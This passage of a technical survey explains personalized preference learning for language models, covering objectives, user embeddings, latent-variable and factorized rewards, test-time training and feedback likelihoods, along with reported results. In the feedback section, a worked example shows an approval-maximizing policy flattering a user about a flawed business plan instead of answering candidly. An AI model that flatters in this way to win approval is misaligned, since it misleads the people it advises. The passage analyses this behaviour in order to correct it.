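in which the social policy π_s is the average of the personal policies π_p. They describe π_s as the learning objective of current alignment practice.

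If each student gets their own best response, the average of the personal policies is 80% general advice and 20% grant advice. Training on the pooled votes gives the same mixture when β = 1. But when β = 0.5, it gives general advice 94% of the time, while the average of the personal policies stays at 80%. The identity is therefore better read as a definition of a social policy than as a description of what pooled training produces.

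Even where the identity holds, the social policy is a poor substitute for the personal ones. Giving every student the 80/20 mixture yields an average utility of only 0.52, compared with 0.68 when each student gets the right advice. Both arrangements hand out the two kinds of advice in exactly the same proportions. For a given prompt, the difference between them is

Σ_y Cov_u( π_u(y|x), r(x,y,u) ),

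where the covariance is positive if the users who receive a response more often are also the ones who value it more. Each kind of advice contributes 0.08 here, for a total of 0.16. So the gain comes from matching responses to users, and a developer who measured only how varied a model's responses were would miss it entirely.

### When users need weights

Xie and colleagues' formula contains no weights for different users, and with fully separate policies it needs none. Suppose a developer maximized

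Σ_u w_u · J_u(π_u)

with any positive weights w_u. Each policy appears in only one term, so the sum is largest when every user's term is largest, whatever the weights. It doesn't matter either whether a reward of 0.6 means the same thing for two different people. The problem of comparing utilities between people, which the shared objective can't avoid, disappears.

Trade-offs between users return when their policies share parameters. Developers have good reasons to share them. Xie and colleagues note that a single user often provides too little feedback to learn from, and Tang and colleagues aim to serve all their personas with as few parameters as possible. But with limited capacity or data, a change to the shared parameters that helps one user can hurt another, so the developer needs a rule for balancing their preferences. Ordinary training uses a weighted sum across users. Zhang and colleagues,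 for example, maximize the average reward over the users and queries in their training data, which weights each user by how often they appear. Tang and colleagues avoid unequal weights by giving each persona 100 training comparisons, but real users are unlikely to contribute so evenly.

In the extreme case, a model receives no information about the user and has to use the same parameters for everyone. In the college example, the best choice for such a model is to give advice about grants. But if higher-income students supplied more than 90% of the training data, general advice would have the higher average reward.

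Rescaling the rewards can also reverse the result. Suppose the developer rescales each student's rewards to run from 0 to 1 so that all students count equally. Each student's preferred response is then worth 1 and the other 0, so general advice wins, as it did in the vote, with an average reward of 0.8 against 0.2.

Some reinforcement learning methods routinely rescale rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by their standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues show that if these statistics are pooled across users, a user's training signal can be wrong, and that the error grows as the user's own mean and standard deviation get further from the pooled values. For instance, a response might look bad only because it went to someone whose rewards are usually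 low.

One remedy for mixing different users' rewards is to compare each user's rewards with running statistics for that user. Wang and colleagues use running statistics for clusters of similar users, which raised accuracy at picking the next film out of four from 63.8% to 65.8%. But in their formula for standard GRPO, each group of responses is already sampled for a single user preference, so the small improvement may not come from separating different users' rewards.

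Dividing by each user's own spread can also discard information about how much that user has at stake. If a policy gives each kind of advice half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.05 for higher-income students and 0.45 for lower-income students. After the division, the gap between the two responses is 2 for every student, and a model that couldn't tell the students apart would again follow the majority. The adjustment makes sense if some users merely have rewards on a larger scale, without having more at stake.

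### A fuller formula

Xie and colleagues' formula is useful because it is simple, but it omits several things that a working system has to deal with, including the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Kang keeps this penalty, and the best policy for each user then has the same form as in the standard objective, with r(x,y,u) in place of r(x,y).

The penalty can cancel the gain from personalization. Suppose the rewards equal the students' utilities, β = 1, and the reference policy gives each kind of advice half the time. Higher-income students then get general advice only 52% of the time, and lower-income students get grant advice 71% of the time. Average utility is 0.59, slightly less than the 0.60 from always giving grant advice. The inequality still holds for the penalized objective, as long as the same penalty applies to the shared policy. The best shared policy would then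 have an average utility of only 0.55.

Different users also ask different questions. If each user has a fully separate policy and there is enough data, this doesn't change the solution, because the best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the user sends it. But when users share parameters, training favors common prompts over rare ones, so someone who asks unusual questions may get worse answers.

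The basic objective also omits context and time. Guan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants professional replies in technical discussions and empathetic ones in casual conversation, but they report that most studies assume preferences stay constant. They also treat helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as limits on what a user's preferences can justify.

Finally, the model has access to u only through some representation of the user, such as a profile or a record of past choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the reward as r_u(x,y|C_u), where C_u is a set of the user's earlier comparisons.

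The following formula combines these elements. It is a synthesis, and none of the works discussed here writes it in full.

maximize over θ: Σ_u w_u · E_{(x,c,t) ~ D_u}[ E_{y ~ π_θ(·|x,c,z_u)}[ r_t(x,y,u,c) ] − β · KL( π_θ(·|x,c,z_u) ‖ π_ref(·|x,c) ) ]

subject to π_θ ∈ Π

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in Xie and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters, which users may share | Not specified |
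| w_u | The weight on user u | None needed if policies are separate |
| D_u | The prompts, contexts and times at which u uses the model | One distribution of prompts for everyone |
| z_u | What the model receives about user u | The user, u |
| r_t(x,y,u,c) | How well y satisfies u in context c at time t | r(x,y,u) |
| β · KL | The cost of departing from the reference policy | None |
| Π | The policies that respect the limits | All policies |

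Earlier objectives are special cases of this one. If z_u is the same for everyone but the rewards differ, the solution is the best shared policy, which in the college example favours grant advice. Replacing those rewards with the single reward fitted to pooled votes gives the standard objective, which favours general advice. A developer could therefore improve on the standard objective without telling the model anything about who is asking, but would first need to estimate how much each response is worth to different users.

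## How is an individual user represented?

A model usually learns about a user from a short record. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, contains real people's ratings of replies from a range of language models they talked with. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that PRISM has an average of 5.7 conversations per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, note that training a separate model for someone typically takes thousands of data points. A developer therefore has to supplement each user's record with data from other users. Every form of the user representation z_u depends on an assumption about how people's preferences resemble one another.

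### What a short history is worth

Different people could have made the same earlier comparisons, C_u, and a system that sees nothing else has to treat them all alike. The best it can do is pick, for each possible history, the response with the highest average reward among the people who might be behind it:

y*(x, C_u) = argmax over y of E[ r(x,y,u′) | C_u ]

The average is over users u′, weighted by how likely each is given C_u. This rule gives the best shared response when there is no history and the user's own best response when the history is complete. If the objective includes the penalty for deviating from the reference policy, the best policy has the same closed form as before, with this averaged reward in place of r.

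In the college example, 80% of students are higher-income and slightly prefer general advice, while 20% are lower-income and need advice about grants. Suppose a student compares the two kinds of advice once and has an 80% chance of picking the one that is better for them.

| The student's choice | How often it happens | Chance that the student is lower-income | Average utility of general advice | Average utility of grant advice |
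|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| General advice | 68% | 6% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Grant advice | 32% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Without evidence, the system should give everyone grant advice, for an average utility of 0.60. After one comparison, it should give each student the advice they chose, for an average of 0.68 · 0.571 + 0.32 · 0.75 = 0.628. Knowing every student's income group would raise the average to 0.68, so one comparison provides about a third of the possible gain. Further comparisons of the same quality add less each time. The average is 0.644 after two, 0.653 after three, 0.665 after five and 0.676 after ten.

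The rule can favor a response that is worse for the most likely kind of user. A student with no history is probably higher-income, but grant advice is still the better response because a lower-income student gains 0.9 from it and a higher-income student loses only 0.1. The system should give grant advice whenever the chance that the student is lower-income exceeds 10%.

Noisier choices can make a single comparison useless. If students follow the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1, a student who picks general advice has a 12% chance of being lower-income, which is too high to justify changing the advice. Two comparisons help, but they raise the average only to 0.607.

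Giving the user's history to a reward model that learns from comparisons makes it better at predicting the user's next choice, which isn't the same as estimating average utility. The model still in effect takes a majority vote, but among people with the same history. In the earlier example where choices are right 80% of the time, half of the students who picked grant advice once are higher-income, so the group's next choices will split evenly. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward therefore rates the two kinds of advice as equal, although grant advice is worth 0.75 to these students on average and general advice 0.35.

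### An embedding for each known user

Li and colleagues keep the annotator's identity with each comparison, so that the data become (x, y⁺, y⁻, u). Their method, Personalized-RLHF or P-RLHF, learns an embedding for each user, which is a block of numbers that training adjusts along with the model. In the version that allows for individual preferences, user i's embedding is

z_i = z_0 + o_i

A user's embedding adds a personal offset, o_i, to z_0, which all users share. An unknown user gets z_0 alone. The embedding has the same format as a few words of text, and the model takes it as input along with the prompt and any description the user has supplied of themselves. Setting every offset to zero restores the assumption that all users have the same preferences.

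The developer trains the embeddings and the model together with P-DPO, a version of Direct Preference Optimization in which the policy depends on the user. At its core is the loss

−E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x,z_u) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x,z_u) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Each comparison by user i changes the shared parameters, z_0, and o_i. Only user i's comparisons change o_i. The formula works with little data if a small offset can describe how people differ from a common core. Li and colleagues report that P-RLHF matched individual preferences better than non-personalized training or prompting. Two of their three tasks used synthetic preferences, and the third was a real-world conversation task with 1,500 users.

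The weakness is that people who arrive after training have no offset until someone trains one for them, and z_0 alone may not serve them well. The general rule implies that a student with no history should be told about grants, but the loss depends only on users' choices, most of which favour general advice.

### Inferring the user from a few comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table of embeddings with a network that computes each user's embedding. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) treats z as a latent variable, one that is not observed but explains the user's choices. An encoder network reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a distribution q(z|C_u), with a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z. The reward model then scores responses as r(x,y,z). VPL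 can train on ordinary preference data, provided that the data includes several comparisons identified as coming from the same person.

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of each user's choices, averaged over every value that z might take:

log ∫ P(C_u|z) p(z) dz

Here p(z) is a prior, the distribution that z has before any evidence, usually a standard normal. Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. Multiplying and dividing by q inside it turns it into an average over q, and because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

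log ∫ P(C_u|z) p(z) dz ≥ E_{z~q}[ log P(C_u|z) ] − KL( q(z|C_u) ‖ p(z) )

Training maximizes the right-hand side. The first term favours values of z that predict the user's choices. The second term penalizes information about the user, measured by how far the encoder's output for that user departs from the prior. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing chance patterns in a short history.

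The result, q, approximates the distribution over users that the general rule requires. Averaging r(x,y,z) over q would implement the rule, whereas a policy that conditions on one value of z relies on a single guess about the user. The spread of q also indicates whose preferences are still unclear and which question to ask next.

Fitted reward gaps can be much larger for one user than for another. If someone always picks the blunt reply, the fitted gap grows without limit, because a larger gap always predicts those choices better. Users with the largest gaps would then have the most influence on a single policy trained on everybody's rewards. In VPL, Poddar and colleagues address this with a classifier that predicts the winner of each pair, which keeps the scores within fixed bounds. Like other ways of equalizing users' rewards, this removes any sign that one user has more at stake.

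Poddar and colleagues (2024) tested VPL on three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks with conflicting user preferences, and reported gains of 10–25% over earlier methods on the language tasks. Newer tests have not reproduced these gains. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Using Context Is Not Enough*) re-ran VPL on a benchmark that follows Poddar and colleagues' design, with two types of simulated user. VPL predicted 50.2% of choices correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

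### Posterior collapse

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL's encoder often ends up giving nearly the same output for everyone, and the reward model stops using z, leaving one reward shared by all users. This is posterior collapse, a well-known failure of models with latent variables.

The training objective can encourage this. Kim and Kim average the first term over the user's comparisons and put an adjustable weight, here called ρ, on the KL term. In the college example, with choices that are right 80% of the time, knowing a student's income group raises the average log-probability of a choice from −0.63 to −0.50, a gain of 0.13. Encoding the group exactly adds at least 0.50 to the KL term, so it improves the objective only if ρ is below about 0.25. At a higher weight, the model scores better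 by encoding less about the user, and it may score best by encoding nothing.

Kim and Kim give two other causes. Human feedback is noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder's early output is unreliable and the reward model learns to ignore it. A powerful reward model can also predict many choices from the prompt and response alone. On a toy dataset about favourite pets, with a single prompt, the encoder clearly separated users with different tastes into clusters. On more realistic data, where simulated users cared about qualities such as helpfulness or honesty, the clusters merged.

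One experiment tested whether the encoder had collapsed by creating an opposite for each user, with the chosen and rejected responses exchanged in every comparison. A collapsed encoder gave the same output for the user and the opposite, while a working encoder reversed the sign of the mean and left the variance unchanged. On the pets data, the encoder collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter model but not with a 3-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that a stronger reward model has less need for the user representation z, though two models are weak evidence.

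Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to show this mirror pattern. For each user it adds the loss

½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + a · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

where μ is the mean, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, a balances the two parts, and cos measures whether two vectors point the same way. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. An encoder that gives both users the same nonzero mean pays the full price of 1 on the first part. SPL also allows q to take more complicated shapes than a normal distribution, and it lets z affect the reward more when the evidence about the user is strong.

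Under the mirror assumption, reversing all of a user's choices also reverses the ones that nearly everybody would make, so the fictitious opposite of a user who likes short, accurate answers prefers long, false ones. The encoder may then use part of z to encode a distinction that no real pair of users would need. Kim and Kim report that SPL reduces collapse and improves prediction. In tests by Wang and colleagues on the two-type benchmark, SPL scored 52.7% with one underlying model and 50.6% with another, so it may have reduced collapse without much benefit.

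### A weighted sum of shared rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues make a stronger assumption, which is easier to fit. Their method, PReF, supposes that everyone cares about the same few aspects of a response and that people differ only in how much weight they give each one:

r(x,y,u) = Σ_j λ_{u,j} · φ_j(x,y)

The φ_j are base reward functions that all users share, and each user is now represented only by the weights λ_u. Suppose φ₁ measures warmth and φ₂ measures brevity. The nervous speaker's warm reply scores (1.0, 0.2) and the blunt one scores (0.1, 0.9). Someone with weights (2, 1) values the warm reply at 2.2 and the blunt one at 1.1, while someone with weights (0.5, 2) values them at 0.9 and 1.85.

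PReF learns the base functions from data in which several people judge the same pairs of responses. It models the log-odds of their choices as a grid with one row per user and one column per pair. This grid is the product of two much smaller grids, one of user weights and one of base scores. Fitting both at once is unstable, so Shenfeld and colleagues start from a standard matrix decomposition of the recorded choices and then refine it. The solution isn't unique, because the base functions can be mixed and the weights adjusted to compensate without changing any prediction. Interpreting a learned weight as "this user cares about warmth" therefore requires checking what the base function measures.

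For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and finding λ_u is an ordinary logistic regression. The linear form also simplifies the general rule. Since the average of a weighted sum is the sum with averaged weights,

E[ r(x,y,u′) | C_u ] = Σ_j E[ λ_{u′,j} | C_u ] · φ_j(x,y),

the system needs only the average of the plausible weights to choose a response. Their spread still matters for deciding what to ask.

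PReF asks about the pair of responses for which the plausible weights disagree most about the reward gap. Write Δφ for the difference between two responses' base scores. The method looks for the pair with the largest

Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ, where H = Σ_s σ′(gap_s) · Δφ_s Δφ_sᵀ + cI

The sum runs over the questions already asked, gap_s is the estimated reward gap in question s, σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, c is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. H is large in directions that earlier questions covered, especially when the estimated gap was small, so its inverse is large in directions that are still uncertain. For example, after several pairs that differ in warmth, the next pair will tend to differ in something else, such as brevity. A language model then writes two responses that differ in the desired way.

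With questions chosen this way, 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues report matching the performance of standard preference training with up to 30 times fewer answers. But the question with the most uncertain answer may not be the most useful. By the college calculation, a question has value only if some answer to it would change what the system does. The system may know little about a user's taste in jokes, but learning it doesn't help if the user only asks about tax.

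When language models simulated the users, PReF needed only five answers from a new user to beat a standard reward model. With real people, responses aligned to the individual won 67% of comparisons against the default responses of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The second result is more persuasive because the people were judging for themselves. However, the default responses had not been tuned to these users even as a group, so some of the advantage could come from changes that all of them liked.

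LoRe, another method from 2025, uses the same kind of sum. The *Uncertainty-Aware* paper treats the weights in this family as nonnegative shares that add up to 1. This keeps any one user's rewards from being far larger than other users' rewards, but it also means that the weights can't represent a user who dislikes something that a base function rewards.

The same paper's own method, Variational Reward Factorization, combines the weighted sum with VPL's idea of describing the user by a distribution. Each comparison i yields a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and the method combines them as

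μ_u = Σ_i (μ_i/σ_i²) / Σ_i (1/σ_i²), σ_u² = 1 / Σ_i (1/σ_i²)

so that confident evidence counts for more. Each base function has a normal distribution of its own, and the user's weight on it depends on how close the two distributions are. New users need no further training. The loss also shrinks the predicted reward gap when the base functions disagree, dividing it by √(1 + 0.39v), where v is the weighted variance of their individual gaps. If a user puts equal weight on two base functions with gaps of 3 and −1, the mean gap is 1 and v is 4, and the predicted chance of the choice falls from 73% to 65%.

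The formula for σ_u² doesn't depend on whether the μ_i agree. Two comparisons that point in opposite directions therefore reduce the model's uncertainty about the user just as two consistent ones would. The conflict can still show up in the weights, which spread across several base functions if the combined mean lands between them. The paper reports better predictions than VPL, PReF and LoRe on three benchmarks, including PRISM, so not all of its evidence comes from simulated users.

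### Representing the user in text

The simplest representation is the user's history, pasted into the prompt. A language model can also condense that history into a written profile, as the 2026 method PLUS learns to do. Users can read and correct a profile, although it can go out of date. There is some evidence that models can use such profiles. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a model personalized better, without any training, when given a description of someone's preferences that a person had inferred from past interactions.

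Raw histories seem to work less well, at least for reward models. Wang and colleagues tested whether these models use the choices recorded in a user's history or only the text of the options. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the text, which should reverse each user's preferences. On average, only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

The models did use the histories. On the two-type benchmark, adding them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing which questions a user had asked before. Even a perfect model wouldn't necessarily change every prediction, because a history full of false answers chosen by the user may be better evidence of faulty labels than of unusual taste. Still, the 14% figure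 is hard to reconcile with the models having learned what each user likes.

### Training a model to adapt quickly

Another option is to let each user change a few of the reward model's own parameters. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do this with a weighted sum of base rewards. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns a starting point λ_0 from which a few steps of training lead to good weights for almost anyone. For each user in the training data, the inner step is

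λ_u = λ_0 − s · ∇L_u(λ_0)

where L_u is the Bradley–Terry loss on a few of the user's comparisons, ∇ is its gradient and s is the step size. The outer step tests λ_u on other comparisons by the same user and adjusts λ_0 and the base functions to make the result better. It gives extra weight to users whose choices remain hard to predict, so that the method doesn't settle for serving typical people.

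A single comparison can reverse the ranking of the warm and blunt replies. With starting weights λ_0 = (1, 1), the warm reply leads by 0.2. If a new user picks the blunt reply and the step size s is 1, the weights become about (0.51, 1.38), and the blunt reply leads by 0.51. This approach assumes that new users will resemble those in the training data closely enough for the same starting weights and step size to suit them.

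Wang and colleagues adapt a matrix inside the network instead. Their method, P-TTT, uses test-time training, in which a model updates some parameters while it is in use. Let k be the vector of internal activity that the network computes at the end of a response. For a network with a single layer of this kind, they show that the reward for a new response changes by

A · Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · k

where A depends on the step size and on the network's learned parameters, and k_i⁺ and k_i⁻ belong to the responses that the user chose and rejected in comparison i. When A is positive, a response gains reward to the extent that it resembles what the user chose more than what they rejected. P-TTT therefore assumes that similarity inside the network tracks similarity in what people like.

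Exchanging the labels therefore reverses the change exactly. In the label test, 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions changed, compared with 14% when the histories were in the prompt. Under the formula, the updates also add up, so ten nearly identical comparisons move the reward ten times as far as one, whereas in logistic regression each would count for less than the last.

The table gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured when each method predicted users' choices, all with the same half-billion-parameter model underneath.

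| Representation of the user | Two user types | Four user types | Users built from mixtures of reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one shared reward | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| History in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Written profile (PLUS) | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Latent variable (VPL) | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Latent variable with swap guidance (SPL) | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
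| Meta-learned weights | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training (P-TTT) | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The methods that adapt parameters did best in this setting, but on the four-type benchmark even P-TTT gained less than six points over a shared reward. The results come from the paper that introduced the winning method, and they cover only simulated users and models of about half a billion and one billion parameters. In the last column, each user is a combination of existing reward models, which is close to how a weighted sum represents people. A method could do well there and still fail with real people whose tastes don't break down so neatly.

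### Testing whether a gain is personal

Scores can rise after personalization for reasons unrelated to the individual user. The extra training may have taught the model the benchmark's format, or a style that everybody likes. One way to check is to give the model another user's representation and see whether the scores drop.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test in September 2026 on LatentPersonal, a method that infers a vector of 16 numbers from a few interactions. The vector adjusts the strength of changes to the model that all users share. For a weight matrix in the network, the change is

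ΔW_u = B · diag(z_u) · A

where A and B are the same for everyone and diag(z_u) is a matrix with the user's numbers along its diagonal. Training uses the responses recorded for each user as targets, so the method learns from examples rather than comparisons.

The model was tested with each user's own vector, another user's vector, the population's average vector, and a set of shared changes with no user vector. Users' own vectors consistently gave the best results. Blending two users' vectors gradually shifted performance from suiting one user to suiting the other. A model with a collapsed latent variable would fail both tests because swapping the vectors would make no difference.

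The controls measure different things. In the college example, giving each student the advice meant for a random other student would amount to the 80/20 mixture, so exchanging the records would lower average utility by 0.16. That proves that the records matter, but the benefit of using them is only 0.08, because the realistic alternative is the best shared response. The average vector is a good stand-in for that alternative if the reward is a weighted sum in real utilities, since averaging the weights then averages the rewards. In a network that uses the vector in more complicated ways, the average may not represent any user and may produce poor responses. A developer should therefore also train the best shared model they can and compare the personalized model with it.

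The main results for LatentPersonal show why such controls are needed. On HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with an assistant, a language model judge rated the personalization of the untrained model's content at 3.57 out of 10. LatentPersonal scored 5.95 with one interaction from the user and only 6.24 with eight. Because one interaction gave most of the gain and ordinary fine-tuning reached 5.57, much of the gain may have come from learning the task. The exchange test that Chen and colleagues ran on this benchmark is better evidence that some of it was specific to the user.

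On PRISM, which has real participants, scores rose more slowly, which is perhaps more believable. The untrained model scored 4.18, and LatentPersonal scored 4.28 after one interaction, 4.82 after two, 5.30 after four and 5.79 after eight. With margins of error of about 0.4, the gain after one interaction is indistinguishable from zero. Putting eight past interactions in the prompt did equally well, at 5.84. The participants never saw these responses, so the scores are a language model's estimates of how well the responses suit them.

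## How does user feedback enter the objective?

A developer can treat user feedback as evidence about an unobserved reward, maximize it directly, or include it as text in the model's input. The same thumbs-up can lead to different behaviour in each case.

### Evidence, target or text

When feedback is evidence, learning has two steps:

r̂ = argmax over r of Σ log P(f | x, y, u, r)

maximize over π: E[ r̂(x,y,u) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

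Here f is a piece of feedback, and P models how likely someone with reward r is to give that feedback on the response. The first step finds the reward that makes the recorded feedback most probable, as in fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. The second step maximizes the developer's best estimate of satisfaction. Feedback matters here only for what it reveals about the reward, so it can be worth asking a question that the user doesn't enjoy answering. PReF chooses its questions by how much the answers would reveal.

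When feedback is the target, there is only one step:

maximize over π: E[ a(x,y,u) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where a is 1 if the user approves of the response and 0 if not. This maximizes how often users approve, whatever their reasons.

When feedback is text, the model's parameters stay fixed and it simply answers with the user's past feedback, F_u, in view:

y ~ π( · | x, F_u )

The system maximizes nothing at this point. Whether the feedback helps depends on what earlier training taught the model to do with such text.

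Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time and a flattering one 80%, so a policy that maximizes approval will flatter. Suppose the developer also knows from other data that flattery adds 2 to the log-odds of approval, however useful the reply is. The log-odds are 0.41 for the candid reply and 1.39 for the flattering one. Subtracting 2 from the flattering reply's log-odds gives −0.61, so the candid reply has the higher estimated reward by about 1.

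The correction has to come from the likelihood. A developer who assumes that approval depends only on how good a reply is will put the flattering one ahead by 0.98 and make the same mistake in two steps instead of one. Thumbs-ups alone can't reveal the error either, because they don't show why people approved. The developer needs some other evidence, such as what users think of the advice after acting on it. (Models can also change what users approve of, which is a separate problem.)

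### The likelihood for each kind of feedback

The table leaves out x and u where they are the same throughout.

| Feedback | Likelihood or loss | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) | Choices depend only on the reward gap |
| The same, with ties allowed | σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − m ) for y₁, σ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) − m ) for y₂, otherwise a tie | People call a tie when the gap seems small, and m sets how small |
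| Best of several responses | exp(r(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)) | The noise is alike for every response |
| Rating, s | ( s − r(y) )² | Everyone uses the scale in the same way |
| Thumbs-up | σ( r(y) − t_u ) | Each user has a fixed standard, t_u |
| Edit of y into y′ | σ( r(y′) − r(y) ) | The user only made changes that improved the text |
| Stated wish, w | A reward r(x,y,w) from a model that reads w | Users want what they ask for |
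| Follow-up message, o | P(o given x, y and r) | The developer knows how satisfied and dissatisfied people reply |

A full ranking is a series of best-of-several choices. Raheja and Pochhi give the usual formula, the Plackett–Luce model, which multiplies the probability of the first choice by the probability of the second from the remaining responses, and so on. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability that people rank the responses in that order is 0.67 · 0.73, or about 49%. Ties need their own term because a forced choice between equally good responses looks like a preference. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to handle ties.

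Unlike comparisons, ratings can reveal people's average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward fitted to people's utilities by least squares converges to that average, even when the developer doesn't know who gave which rating. In the college example, it would correctly score grant advice at 0.60 and general advice at 0.50, but only if the students' ratings equal their utilities.

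Raheja and Pochhi describe Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the policy on responses labeled good or bad, without preference pairs. It uses different loss functions for good and bad responses, based on the psychological finding that people dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

A user's edit can be used in two losses. The loss in the table treats the edited text as better than the draft. A developer could instead train the model to imitate the edited text by minimizing −log π(y′|x,z_u), which treats that text as what the user wanted. This is a stronger assumption, since people often stop editing once a draft is good enough.

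### Learning from real conversations

Most users never rate a response, but many react to it in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much feedback these messages contain in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o sorted the messages into types.

| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
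| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.3% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. Praise is so rare that a developer can't take its absence as a sign of dissatisfaction.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In both, a language model first summarizes the user's past conversations as a written persona, p_u. In the first method, the model rewrites a response in light of the user's complaint, and the rewrite becomes y⁺ and the original becomes y⁻. The loss is the same as in P-DPO, except that the written persona replaces the learned embedding and the reference policy is also conditioned on the persona.

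The second method covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 responses, and an existing reward model scores them after reading the persona:

y⁺ = argmax over n of r(y_n | x, p_u), y⁻ = argmin over n of r(y_n | x, p_u)

The same kind of DPO training follows. The first method treats a complaint as evidence that the user would prefer the rewrite, although the user never saw it. In the second, the reward model receives past feedback only as text, so the result depends on whether that model can predict what a given persona would like.

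To test the models, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each tested model's response with ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new response when the tested model had a persona in its prompt.

| Training | Fits the user | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
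| Reward model without personas | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Much of the overall gain didn't depend on information about the user. Rewriting without feedback raised the score by 16 points, and the feedback added 7.6 more. Personas in the reward model added 4.1 points. The untrained model scored slightly lower overall with a persona (31.3%) than without one (32.5%).

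In a study, ten people preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They judged turns from other people's conversations, and the comparison doesn't separate personal improvements from general ones.

To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to fit around them. This also weakens the training data, because a user who complained that an answer was vague was complaining about ChatGPT's answer, not the Llama answer in the training pair.

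The first method improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with filtering but by only 2.5 without it. One filter removes any rewrite that the persona-reading reward model scores below the original, so the model's score can override the user's feedback. Jin and colleagues count signals "misaligned with common expectations" as noise. This is reasonable for harmful requests, but it could also remove the unusual tastes that personalization is supposed to serve.

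### Self-distillation from follow-up messages

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a separate reward model nor rewritten responses. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses triples (x, y, o), where o is the user's next message. It compares the model's original policy with its hindsight policy, π(·|x,o), which is the same model after reading o. For each token y_i, a word or part of a word, it calculates

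A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) )

where y_<i is the response up to that point. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. If the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5 and now gives it 0.05, A_i is −2.3, and training makes that continuation less likely. Equivalently, the model minimizes

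L_SDPO = Σ_i KL( π(·|x,y_<i) ‖ π̄(·|x,o,y_<i) )

where the bar means that the hindsight policy stays fixed during the update. Training thus teaches the model to answer from the start as it would have answered if it had already read the user's reaction.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an interpretation in terms of reward. They assume that the chance of message o is proportional to p(o|x) · exp(r(x,y,o)), where p(o|x) is how common the message is after the prompt and r(x,y,o) is the reward of continuing with it. They also assume that reading o changes the model's probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule would. The log-ratio for a whole response, averaged over the user's possible messages, is then

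r(x,y) − log Z(x,y)

This looks like the expression DPO uses, but Z now depends on the response as well as the prompt, so it doesn't cancel. Raising r(x,y,o) by 1 for every possible message makes the response better by 1 but also raises log Z(x,y) by 1. Under these assumptions, the expression equals the KL divergence between the user's reactions to this response and p(o|x), so a response that always provoked the same unusual complaint would score highly.

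SDPO seems to work because the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, learning only that a complaint was coming would make the offending response more likely. The hindsight prompt instead includes an instruction to use the later message as guidance, so the model avoids the problem. The experiments therefore support SDPO better than the derivation does.
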